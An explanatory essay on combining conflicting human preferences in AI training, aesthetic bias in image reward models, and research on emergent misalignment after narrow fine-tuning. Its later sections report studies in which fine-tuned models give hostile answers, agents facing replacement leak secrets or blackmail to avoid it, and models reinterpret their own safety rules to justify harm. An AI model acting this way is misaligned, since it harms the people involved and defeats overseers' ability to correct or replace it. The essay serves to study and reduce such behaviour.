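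Pooling the choices also differs from averaging the raters' scores. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that the best target for a single model that has to serve everybody is the average score across types of user. In the example, the average gap is 0.7 × 2.2 − 0.3 × 2.2, or about 0.88, so both methods favour the puns. But they would disagree if the 70 per cent chose A only three times in four and the 30 per cent chose B 99 times in 100. The pooled rate would still favour A, at 53 per cent, but the average gap would favour B by 0.61. Shirali and colleagues point out that a company needs extra information about its raters to calculate this average. Even then, the gap measures how consistently someone chooses, which may not be how much the choice matters to them, since a person can always choose blue pens without caring much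 about the colour.

### A voting rule inside the training

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference training combines conflicting judgments by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of winning a comparison with the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each answer any score.

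Suppose raters compare three speeches. One imitates the colleague's stammer, one teases him about his coffee, and the third is a slightly wordier version of the coffee speech. Fifty-five per cent of raters rank the imitation first, the coffee speech second and the wordier version last. The other 45 per cent rank the coffee speech first, the wordier version second and the imitation last. The imitation wins 55 per cent of its comparisons with each of the other speeches, so its Borda count is 55 per cent. The coffee speech wins 45 per cent of its comparisons with the imitation and all of its comparisons with the wordier version, so its Borda count is the average, 72.5 per cent. A reward model would therefore score the coffee speech highest.

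This is the kinder result, but it depends on the wordier version happening to be included. Without that version, the imitation would have won, even though nobody's opinion of it would have changed. Halpern and colleagues explain that chatbots make this problem worse because they produce many near-copies of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but then somebody has to decide what counts as close.

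Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 55 per cent pretended to prefer the wordier version to the original coffee speech, the original's count would fall to 45 per cent and the imitation would win. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which raters gain nothing by lying. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's ranking. Under that rule, however, a single cruel rater could decide the outcome.

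Siththaranjan and colleagues worry more about people with a lot at stake. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students with low incomes. Training on their ratings teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This helps most users slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

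As a partial remedy, they trained reward models to give each answer a range of scores, which is wide when people judge the answer by different standards. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had looked for helpful answers and others for harmless ones. They then gave the models pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher in 25 per cent of pairs. One of the new models did so in 32 per cent when the researchers used its average scores, but in only 13 per cent when they used the low end of each range. It recognised helpful answers equally well either way. A designer can therefore treat disagreement as a warning, even without knowing who disagreed or why.

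Later work gives reasons for both more and less alarm. Halpern and colleagues report that a simple reward model, which must score every answer with the same few parameters, can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. Gölz and colleagues had earlier found that preference training can fall enormously short of the highest possible average satisfaction among users who differ. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the worst cases to a mismatch between the answers that raters compared and the answers the chatbot gave before training. Without that mismatch, ordinary training does about as well as any method could. But this average covers only users, so it leaves out people who never use the chatbot but are harmed by its answers.

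### Four ways to handle a split

A company that knows about the split between lovers of puns and lovers of stories has at least four options.

| Response | What it does with the 70–30 split | What it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Personalise | Gives each group its own scores, with gaps of 2.2 in opposite directions | Bare likings |
| Average | Gives everyone a gap of about 0.88 in favour of A | Shared defaults with little at stake |
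| Weight qualified judges | If each of the 30 per cent counts three times, A's pooled rate falls to 45 per cent and B wins narrowly | Cultivated taste, and hard moral questions |
| Set limits | Rules out a draft that would wrong someone, whatever its score | Moral claims of third parties |

If a love of puns is just a personal preference, personalising the speech is clearly best. An average would needlessly give the 30 per cent a speech they dislike. Averaging makes sense when people have to share one result, such as the default length of answers to new users the company knows nothing about.

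Sometimes raters' preferences have no sensible average. Different majorities may prefer puns to a story, a story to a poem, and a poem to puns, even though each rater is consistent. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that always giving the answer with the highest Borda count hides this lack of consensus. Nash learning instead trains the model to vary its answers, so that no other policy would beat it in a majority of comparisons. Varying the answers is a reasonable compromise when raters disagree about puns, stories and poems, but it would be a strange one when they disagree about mocking a colleague's stammer, because the colleagues who were mocked would gain nothing from others being spared.

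For cultivated taste, the choice depends on why people differ. If the 30 per cent have heard hundreds of farewell speeches and know that puns fall flat in a large room, their opinion deserves extra weight. If good judges also disagree, perhaps because some are more sentimental than others, Hume would call the difference blameless, and the company can go back to personalising. Even where experts agree, their judgment is only advice, so a user who wants bad puns for his own amusement should be able to have them.

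Qualified judges can also help with moral questions, for example by noticing that a joke which looks harmless would humiliate someone. But their verdicts are only evidence about what is wrong. A company combining judgments could give theirs too little weight to prevent a cruel result, or so much that their own prejudices decide it. Some protections for other people therefore need to hold however the judgments are weighted.

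### A majority and the person it laughs at

Now suppose A is the speech that imitates the colleague's stammer and B is the one about coffee, with the same 70–30 split. The arithmetic is the same, but it now omits the person with the most at stake, the colleague, who is neither a rater nor a user.

If the raters chose according to what they enjoy, the 70 per cent are probably right that they would enjoy the imitation. But their enjoyment doesn't give them permission to humiliate somebody, however large the majority. Only the colleague could give that permission, as he might by asking for a speech that made fun of his own stammer. If the raters instead judged the imitation acceptable, their choices are evidence that it is, but weak evidence if they never considered what it would be like for him to sit through it.

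*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) makes the same point about politics. A population might strongly support a discriminatory policy without making it just, so people's preferences are relevant evidence but can't be the final standard. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) formally separates predicting how a population would judge a question from reaching a judgment and justifying it from a moral principle and the relevant facts. A model can succeed at either task and fail at the other, so even if a reward model predicts the 70 per cent perfectly, the imitation may still be unacceptable.

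A utilitarian might answer that the company should add the colleague's distress to the sum, weighted by how bad it is. At an office party, that would probably be enough to rule out the imitation. But if someone films the speech and ten million strangers each get a moment's amusement from it, the total could favour humiliating him. Some utilitarians would accept that result. Those who reject it have a reason to want a limit on how he may be treated, as well as a larger weight on his distress. Gabriel describes rights as claims that individuals hold against collectives and that resist this kind of adding up. He also warns that it may be hard to make a system respect rights reliably if it is trained to maximise a score.

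Limits can also be too broad. People who hate puns are not wronged when somebody else hears one, and if distaste alone justified a veto, anyone could forbid whatever they disliked. A company should be able to justify a limit by saying who would be harmed without it, and how.

### Requests for ugly pictures

Where nobody else is at risk, a company can make the opposite mistake and impose the average judgment on people who have asked for something different. Guo and colleagues tested image reward models for this mistake. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary picture captions to ask for features that people usually consider faults, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Image generators then produced one picture from each original caption and one from each rewrite.

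The researchers gave reward models both pictures and the rewritten request, and checked which picture scored higher. Another AI model judged which picture matched the request better, and its ratings agreed closely with those of human judges. HPSv3, whose makers kept only raters who matched professional artists, chose correctly 38 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. An earlier version, HPSv2.1, was right 57 per cent of the time. BLIP-L, a small model that matches text to images and has had no training on preferences, was right 97 per cent of the time, so the requests were not too hard to understand. PickScore, which did learn from preferences, still reached 85 per cent, so preference training doesn't have to cause such a large failure.

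The results for emotions were similar. The researchers edited pictures of happy people to make them sad, angry or afraid, changing as little else as they could. When the request described anger, HPSv3 scored the angry picture higher than the happy one only 19 per cent of the time. It scored the matching picture higher 32 per cent of the time for fear and 44 per cent for sadness. An unaligned BLIP model did so 96 per cent of the time for anger, 79 per cent for fear and 95 per cent for sadness.

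Guo and colleagues also used 2,928 photographs with blur, grain or odd exposure, most of it intentional, and compared each with a clean AI picture of the same content. Although the prompts specified the blur or grain, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, which would put human art tenth out of twelve on HPSv3's own ranking of image generators.

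Bias in the scores can spread to the pictures. DanceFlux is an image generator whose developers trained it partly on general aesthetic scores. In about 64 per cent of cases, the picture it made from the rewritten request matched that request no better than the picture it made from the original caption. It could draw happy faces when asked, but it mostly failed with sad, frightened and angry ones. A related generator, Flux Krea, followed the unusual requests best in its family. Its developers had also trained it on preferences, but they used their own team's taste instead of a general standard. This hints that a particular taste may do less damage than an average of everyone's, but Flux Krea also started from a different and less heavily trained model, which could explain the result.

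A developer could reply that most people who ask for a picture want an attractive one. Guo and colleagues accept this as a default, and they don't call HPSv3 a technical failure, since its makers set out to measure general preference. They object when the default overrides a user's clear request for something else. Halpern and colleagues' account of Borda count suggests why that might happen. The rule favours answers that no group strongly dislikes and can give lower scores to answers that divide people.

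The user who wanted a speech imitating a stammer also made a clear request. A company can consistently refuse that request and still provide the badly lit picture of a bus, because the picture doesn't humiliate anyone. A deliberately ugly picture of a real classmate would be more like the speech.

### Should AI share our taste completely?

Personalising assumes that it is good for people to get what they like. Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, doubts this assumption when it comes to art. She notes that discussions of aligning AI with human values usually focus on moral values, although the problem as stated covers all human values, including aesthetic ones. She argues that we don't want AI to match our aesthetic values fully.

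In an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*#14 Alice Helliwell*), Helliwell explains that an AI which gave us exactly what we now like would leave no room for another Van Gogh, whose paintings many people disliked at first. AI might even introduce aesthetic values that we don't yet recognise. Her tentative example is the weirdness of early AI pictures, with their extra fingers and misplaced features. The systems failed in ways that no human painter would, and some artists became interested in those failures for their own sake.

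She also expects some mismatch to arise by accident. Image classifiers have relied more on texture than on shape, while people rely more on shape. A system trained on our love of landscapes might learn only that we like green, and produce a lot of it. Helliwell doesn't think every departure from our taste is an improvement. She supports the philosopher Martin Peterson's view that AI should align with some human values without matching all our preferences all the time.

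One of her thought experiments shows where she would limit the pursuit of aesthetic value. Some restaurants serve dinner in the dark so that guests notice the food more. A creative AI might take the idea further and permanently damage people's eyesight to give them a new experience of the world. The result might have some aesthetic value, but we would still want to prevent it for ethical reasons.

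Part of her argument also applies to morals. People have been at least as wrong about right and wrong as they were about Van Gogh, and a system that perfectly matched the values of a slave-owning society would have helped to keep people enslaved. Gabriel similarly thinks it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present-day morality, since we may be making serious moral errors now.

The remedy works less well for moral judgments. People can look away from an AI's paintings if they hate the style, and later generations may admire them. But if an AI acts on a moral view that everybody hates, and the view is wrong, it may hurt people who never agreed to the risk. It can still argue for an unpopular moral view, for example that we neglect the suffering of fish, and leave people to decide whether it is right. So it makes sense to allow an AI a good deal of independence in what it paints and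 in the moral arguments it offers, but much less in what it does to people.

Later approval is also a worse test of moral judgments than of aesthetic ones. If people come to love a strange picture after living with it for years, the picture was probably worth making. But jokes about stammering would still be cruel even if people came to enjoy them after years of hearing them from chatbots.

### Fair principles under disagreement

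Somebody still has to decide which limits an AI system should respect, and people disagree about that too. Gabriel suggests looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, instead of trying to find the true moral theory and build it in. He doubts that any theory we have captures the whole truth. Even if one did, he thinks we couldn't expect to convince everyone of it by evidence and argument, because reasonable people differ about how to live. Building it into a powerful technology would then mean imposing it on those who reject it. He considers three ways of finding principles that people could accept as fair.

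The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. His best candidate is human rights, which one person may support because they believe life is sacred and another because these rights reduce suffering. But people agree most widely on a short list of prohibitions, such as those against violence, which give little guidance about a speech at an office party.

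The second comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides who they are. People who didn't know whether they would be the joker, a laughing guest or the colleague would have good reason to protect the colleague. But Neuman points out that the result depends on how the choosers think about risk. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that each chooser had an equal chance of being anyone and wanted the best outcome on average, which leads to utilitarianism. Someone reasoning that way might accept the filmed speech with its ten million viewers, since the chance of being the colleague is tiny. Rawls thought the choosers would refuse to gamble with their basic liberties and give priority to whoever is worst off.

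The third is to combine people's opinions, which brings back the problems with voting rules. Gabriel is more hopeful about having people discuss and vote on a system's basic principles than about continually adding up their preferences. A vote can give principles a legitimacy that correctness alone would not. People also have a better question to answer when they vote on principles. Someone who would laugh at the imitation may still vote for a rule against mocking people for a disability, especially if she imagines the rule protecting her own child.

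These methods all assume that people are free and equal, which some people reject, so none of them is neutral. Gabriel would also let principles rule out oppressive practices even where most of a society supports them. But people can use these methods without first settling the status of moral judgments. Realists and sentimentalists can both accept a fair rule, realists as the best way to live with people who haven't seen the truth, and sentimentalists as a way to live with people who feel differently. Except in cases like the town's car park, disagreements about beauty seldom need such a rule, because two users can have different pictures on their walls.

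Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), apply a similar standard to two popular aims for AI: following a user's intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both are incomplete and rest on the wrong kind of justification. The speech shows one way they are incomplete. The user intends to mock his colleague, and the word "harmless" leaves open whether a little embarrassment among friends counts as harm.

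Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people a system affects should negotiate standards suited to its role. People who stammer and users who want to be funny would then both have a say in what a speech-writing assistant may do. They might agree on different standards for a tool that helps comedians write about their own lives.

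## How moral and aesthetic training spill over in AI models

Once people have agreed on a standard for a speech-writing assistant, the company still has to train a model to meet it, and training on one kind of judgment can change how a model handles another. Suppose the company wants its assistant to seem quirky, so it fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on a small, chosen set of examples in which the assistant says it loves accordion polka. Experiments since 2025 suggest that this could also affect whether the assistant helps a user mock a stammer.

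In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without mentioning the flaw. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Researchers call broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples emergent misalignment.

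### Unpopular tastes

Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, first looked at the tastes of models that had become misaligned after training on medical disinformation, lies, or examples of cheating to get a high score. When asked open-ended questions about art, music or atmosphere, these models tended to favour things that most people dislike. They were also far more likely than an ordinary model to name a favourite.

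Woodruff then reversed the experiment and asked whether odd tastes alone would make a model misaligned. Claude Sonnet 4, an ordinary model with no instruction to misbehave, helped to generate about 5,000 exchanges from a selection of unpopular tastes. In each exchange, a user asks an open question about a subject such as music or architecture, and the assistant names something unpopular. The answers harm nobody and don't go against anything the user wanted. After fine-tuning on them, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to Betley's questions 15.9 per cent of the time. Betley and colleagues report about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning on insecure code, so the effect of the tastes was smaller, but still large for data with nothing harmful in them.

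A control set of popular tastes, stated in the same contexts and just as forcefully, caused notably less misalignment, so training a chatbot to have favourites does not by itself explain the effect. The unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when Woodruff tried milder answers and longer ones in which the assistant explains its taste. The pattern also held for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

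The examples express only likings, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on bad aesthetic judgments, such as ranking Ogilby as Milton's equal, would have the same effect. Woodruff also relied on language models to confirm that the tastes were unpopular. That check is sensible because a model's behaviour depends on how people write about accordion polka in its training text, but it doesn't show that the tastes are bad, since Van Gogh's first admirers also had unpopular tastes.

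### How large the effect is

*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (Bostock, 2025) followed up Woodruff's result by testing whether crude but harmless training data would have the same effect. Bostock fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, on 200 harmless answers about excrement. For example, when a user asks what they might find on a pavement, the assistant says dog poo. The fine-tuned model rarely gave harmful answers, but it did so more often than a model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions.

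Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, repeated both experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They collected 150 answers to each of eight questions and excluded the incoherent ones. After training on unpopular tastes, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88 per cent) were misaligned. After training on the scatological text, 47 of 1,039 (4.52 per cent) were misaligned.

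A gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The aesthetic set was also 25 times as large as the scatological one, so even a real gap wouldn't show that taste has a special connection with morality. But Gupta and colleagues did not train Llama on popular tastes, so their test can't show whether Woodruff's most important comparison would hold for that model. They say their results don't distinguish between the possible explanations.

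They also checked how much the figures depend on scoring. In these studies another AI model acts as judge, rating each answer from 0 for totally misaligned to 100 for totally aligned, and researchers usually count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30. A judge can easily give exactly 30, so it matters whether 30 counts. Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers in several ways:

| Judge and scoring rule | Misaligned after unpopular tastes | Misaligned after scatological text |
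|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, below 30 | 3.72% | 3.15% |
| GPT-4o mini, 30 or below | 9.62% | 6.78% |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted average of possible scores | 5.88% | 4.52% |
| GPT-5 mini, below 30 | 8.02% | 5.18% |
| GPT-5 mini, 30 or below | 12.87% | 7.18% |

For the model trained on unpopular tastes, the rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent depending on the judge and cut-off. Changing only the judge roughly doubled it. This model did worse than the one trained on scatological text under all five scoring rules, by 0.6 to 5.7 points, but the rules were applied to the same answers, so the five results aren't independent confirmations. The difference between Woodruff's 15.9 per cent and the 5.88 per cent for Llama also doesn't show that the effect shrank, because both the model and the scoring may differ. Comparisons within one study, such as Woodruff's between popular and unpopular tastes, are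 safer.

Newer models may behave differently again. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen sets of bad examples and measured the change in eight kinds of misconduct, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and the two newest models changed least. Qwen's result may have a technical cause, since the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. The paper lists Woodruff's tastes among its available datasets but does not use them in this comparison, so we can only guess how a late-2026 model would respond to them.

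### Four explanations

One reader of Woodruff's post suggested that "ought" has the same structure whether the subject is belief, morals or taste. On this view, training adjusts a model towards a single target, so teaching it bad answers about music would make its moral answers worse too. This resembles the neuroscientists' idea of a common currency of value, and it has the same weakness as an argument for Herbart. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on wrong answers about mathematics or car maintenance also makes it broadly misaligned. If a shared structure links all of these, it covers good and bad answers in general, so it gives no particular reason to class moral judgment as aesthetic.

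Wang and colleagues favour a different explanation, in which fine-tuning strengthens an unpleasant character that the model learned to imitate from its original training text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, to find which features became more active after training on bad advice. One of these responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals joking about their raids. The researchers made ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers by artificially increasing this "toxic persona" feature, and reduced misalignment in misaligned models by decreasing it.

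This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the behaviour changed with it. One of their ten most influential features also responds to scathing reviews of entertainment, so contemptuous writing about taste seems to have some connection with misconduct inside the model. OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), suggests predicting the effects of fine-tuning by asking, "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on?" Someone who answers every question about music with something most people can't stand may be a contrarian who enjoys annoying people, and might also give nasty advice.

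One of Betley and colleagues' controls fits this account. They trained a model on the same insecure code, but in conversations where the user asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. This changed only the character that the code implied, and the model did not become misaligned in the same way.

Woodruff's milder versions fit the troll explanation less well, since a person who explains an odd taste patiently and without much force doesn't sound like a troll. Another reader proposed a sharper test, in which the assistant admits its tastes with some embarrassment. If the misalignment disappeared, the cause would be the smirking tone rather than the taste for polka.

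Another possibility is that the model has learned to say unpopular things, and gives evil answers only because people dislike them. Flat-earth theory is unpopular, and so is selling fake designer handbags. To separate the two explanations, a reader suggested asking about popular advice that may be bad. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, considers "follow your passion" overrated as career advice. If a fine-tuned model kept saying so, that would suggest it had learned to be unpopular, whereas if it began recommending the advice, that would suggest it had learned to be harmful. Someone replied that the standard tests already catch dangerous advice, such as telling a novice to clear a jammed pistol by tapping on the slide. Those tests show that the answers are harmful, but the model might still be giving them because it avoids what most people would say.

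Finally, the cause might be general drift, in which any sufficiently strange training weakens a model's good habits. Bostock's first results seemed to support this. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, began at about 6 for the answers about excrement and about 3 for the ordinary ones, and ended at about 1 for both, so the scatological text had changed the model more. But another reader rewrote the answers in mystical language, so that a farmer spreading manure became consciousness fertilising itself. The loss began higher, at about 7, yet the model became less misaligned than Bostock's. Strangeness alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the misalignment, though it may contribute, since Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, told Bostock that even harmless fine-tuning can produce 1 to 2 per cent misaligned answers on these questions.

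Domingues and colleagues say the explanation of emergent misalignment is contested. The persona account seems the best supported so far, but Wang and colleagues tested it on bad advice and insecure code, not on tastes. Drift probably adds a few percentage points in some models. Unpopularity may be part of the persona account rather than a rival to it, because an unpopular taste could suggest an unpleasant character. The explanation based on the shared structure of "ought" has the least direct evidence.

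A good test would use tastes on which critics and the public disagree, such as concrete buildings that many critics admire but the public hates, and paintings that much of the public loves but critics despise. Training on the critics' favourites should do more harm than training on the public's if the cause is unpopularity, and less if the cause is bad taste. A third version could present both sets apologetically, to test whether the model is picking up a provocative manner.

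If the persona account is right, Woodruff's experiment provides little evidence about how people judge. The model would be linking taste to conduct by inferring character, as a guest might suspect that a man who sneers at the music will also tell cruel jokes. She could be right about him even if she judged music and jokes in entirely different ways. The persona account would also modestly support srconstantin's view that tastes reveal a person's priorities, since people's tastes and conduct would have to go together in the training text, at least in how people write about villains.

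Whichever explanation is right, a company that gives its assistant quirky tastes should check the assistant's moral conduct afterwards. A single score won't be enough, because Domingues and colleagues found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment often differ in which behaviours got worse. Repair may take only a few examples. Wang and colleagues took a model that insecure code had made misaligned and reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent with about 120 examples of secure code. The same amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent. On a broader set of tests, however, some of the bad behaviour remained.

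### Judging beauty without a body

A language model resembles Sibley's man without taste, whose rules for spotting delicate vases could fail if a vase were slightly different. The model has been trained on an enormous number of verdicts, but it has no body with which to feel anything.

*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) compared models with people. In an earlier study, 511 people had each rated the beauty of 18 photographs from a set of 347, chosen their three strongest emotions from a list of 32, and marked on a picture of the body where they felt something. Abe and colleagues put similar questions to three leading models of mid-2025, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

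The models' beauty ratings were close to the human average. They were about 1.3 points too high on a nine-point scale, but rose and fell almost one for one with the human ratings. A model's rating was usually closer to a given participant's than another participant's rating was. This is not very impressive, because people differ so much that any rating near the average will be closer than a randomly chosen person's. The human average was closer still. Like a reward model that pools its raters' judgments, a model may reproduce the average well without matching any particular person's taste.

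The links between beauty and emotion were also mostly similar. For both people and models, beautiful photographs went with joy, admiration and satisfaction, and ugly ones with disgust and disappointment. Awe was an exception, with a strong positive link to beauty in the models' answers but no reliable link in people's. Abe and colleagues suggest that the models may be following what writers on aesthetics say about awe.

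People and models differed much more in their answers about the body. People who found a photograph beautiful tended to feel something in the upper abdomen. The models mostly showed no such link, and instead associated beauty with less sensation in the hands and feet. Part of the difference may come from the method, since people clicked on a picture while models gave a number for each of seven body parts. Developers have also discouraged models from talking as though they had bodies. In an earlier version of Claude's constitution, the document of principles used in its training, Anthropic told Claude to prefer answers that don't imply it has a body.

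So these models could predict ordinary verdicts on ordinary photographs without giving a human account of the feelings behind them. The study doesn't show whether they could handle Sibley's trick vase, because Abe and colleagues did not alter the photographs slightly to see whether the models' ratings changed when people's did. They also asked about beauty, which is a thin concept compared with grace or garishness. Photographs can be ranked by beauty quite well just from which subjects most people like, such as lakes.

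A model's lack of feeling may matter less for judging cruelty. McDowell's anthropologist had to see the point of a moral word but didn't have to share the feelings behind it, and if Elstein and Hurka are right, much of the point of "cruel" has to do with harm. A model can learn a great deal about harm from text, including text by people who stammer. If cruel acts are shapeless, a model will judge them badly from a list of past verdicts alone, but its training text also contains people's reasons for those verdicts.

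Applying a concept well is also different from acting on it. When Wang and colleagues increased the toxic persona feature, GPT-4o recommended more illegal acts but did not make more factual mistakes. A misaligned model might therefore recognise that a speech is cruel and still write it. Tests in which models only label acts as cruel or kind would not detect this problem.

### Teaching by examples and by reasons

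A developer can show a model what to do, explain why, or do both. Anthropic moved towards explanation in January 2026, when it published a new constitution for Claude. According to its announcement, "Claude's new constitution", the document replaces a list of standalone principles with reasons for acting in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including honesty and care, and retired much of its detailed style guidance. In "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI", the company argued that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, and said it was exploring ways to teach them why the principles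 matter.

The reasons a model is given for a preference can affect how that preference generalises. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents explaining an assistant's cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences by the value of affordable things, and the other's by a fondness for American culture. The researchers then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expresses the preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second leaned towards pro-American positions on political questions.

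Both copies had the same cheese preferences, which were bare likings, and the reasons determined what each model learned from them. Two annotators who reject the same speech for different reasons may therefore have given the company very different lessons. The result also makes dumbfounding more worrying for value learning. If an annotator invents a poor reason after the fact, training on her explanation might teach the model to apply that reason to other cases. A company would need to check whether the reasons are good, even when it trusts the verdicts.

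Li and colleagues then tested conduct by having models act as a company's email agent that discovers it may soon be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, for example by leaking secrets. Qwen2.5-32B did harm in 68 per cent of these tests. Training on examples of good answers that included step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 48 per cent. When the model first read documents about the principles and their purpose, and then trained on examples, the rate fell to 5 per cent. For the newer Qwen3-32B, the rates were 54, 14 and 7 per cent. Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to the combination, although Qwen3 did about as well without the documents when given a very large number of reasoned examples.

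These documents contained both rules and reasons, so Li and colleagues also compared three versions of the principles. All three had the same five core rules. The first had nothing else, the second explained the values behind each rule, and the third, which was as long as the second, added more detailed rules. Both longer versions reduced misconduct, but the explanations were better at preventing a model from reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify harm. A model might argue, for example, that a ban on mocking disabilities doesn't cover a stammer. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its rules in this way 20 per cent of the time with only the core rules, 12 per cent with extra rules and 2 per cent with explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

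Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report similar results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In tests that gave it opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime, the model misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant passing up very similar opportunities, but this lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When they used examples in which the assistant also discusses the ethics of what it is doing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

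The most efficient training set consisted of conversations in which a user faces a moral dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer. Although these conversations didn't resemble the tests, they worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times the size, and they did more to improve the model's behaviour in other situations. The crucial step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. Training on close copies of the tests can be like Sibley's man memorising vases, because it improves the score but may not improve conduct elsewhere.

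These experiments are good evidence that AI models generalize better from examples with reasons than from examples alone. They are weaker evidence that the reasons themselves cause the improvement, since the rewritten answers may also be kinder, clearer or more consistent. Researchers at Anthropic, which has publicly chosen to explain its principles, were involved in both studies, so tests by other developers would be valuable. The studies also measured dramatic misconduct by AI agents, which is quite different from writing tactless speeches.

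Such lessons don't always last. Kutasov and colleagues found that improvements from documents about the constitution and from stories about admirable AIs survived later training. But *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models whose early training included extra text about well-behaved AI started out better behaved and still became misaligned like the others after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Text about good behaviour isn't the same as reasons for it, so a model that had learned reasons might resist better. This would have to be tested, ideally with the tastes Woodruff studied among the bad examples.

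All this evidence concerns conduct. Giving a model reasons may help less in teaching it about beauty, if Sibley was right that reasons for finding one drawing beautiful don't carry over to the next. The cheese experiment doesn't count against him, because affordability is a reason to buy a painting but not to find it beautiful. To teach a model grace, a developer would probably need many more examples, and people to keep checking what the model learns from them.
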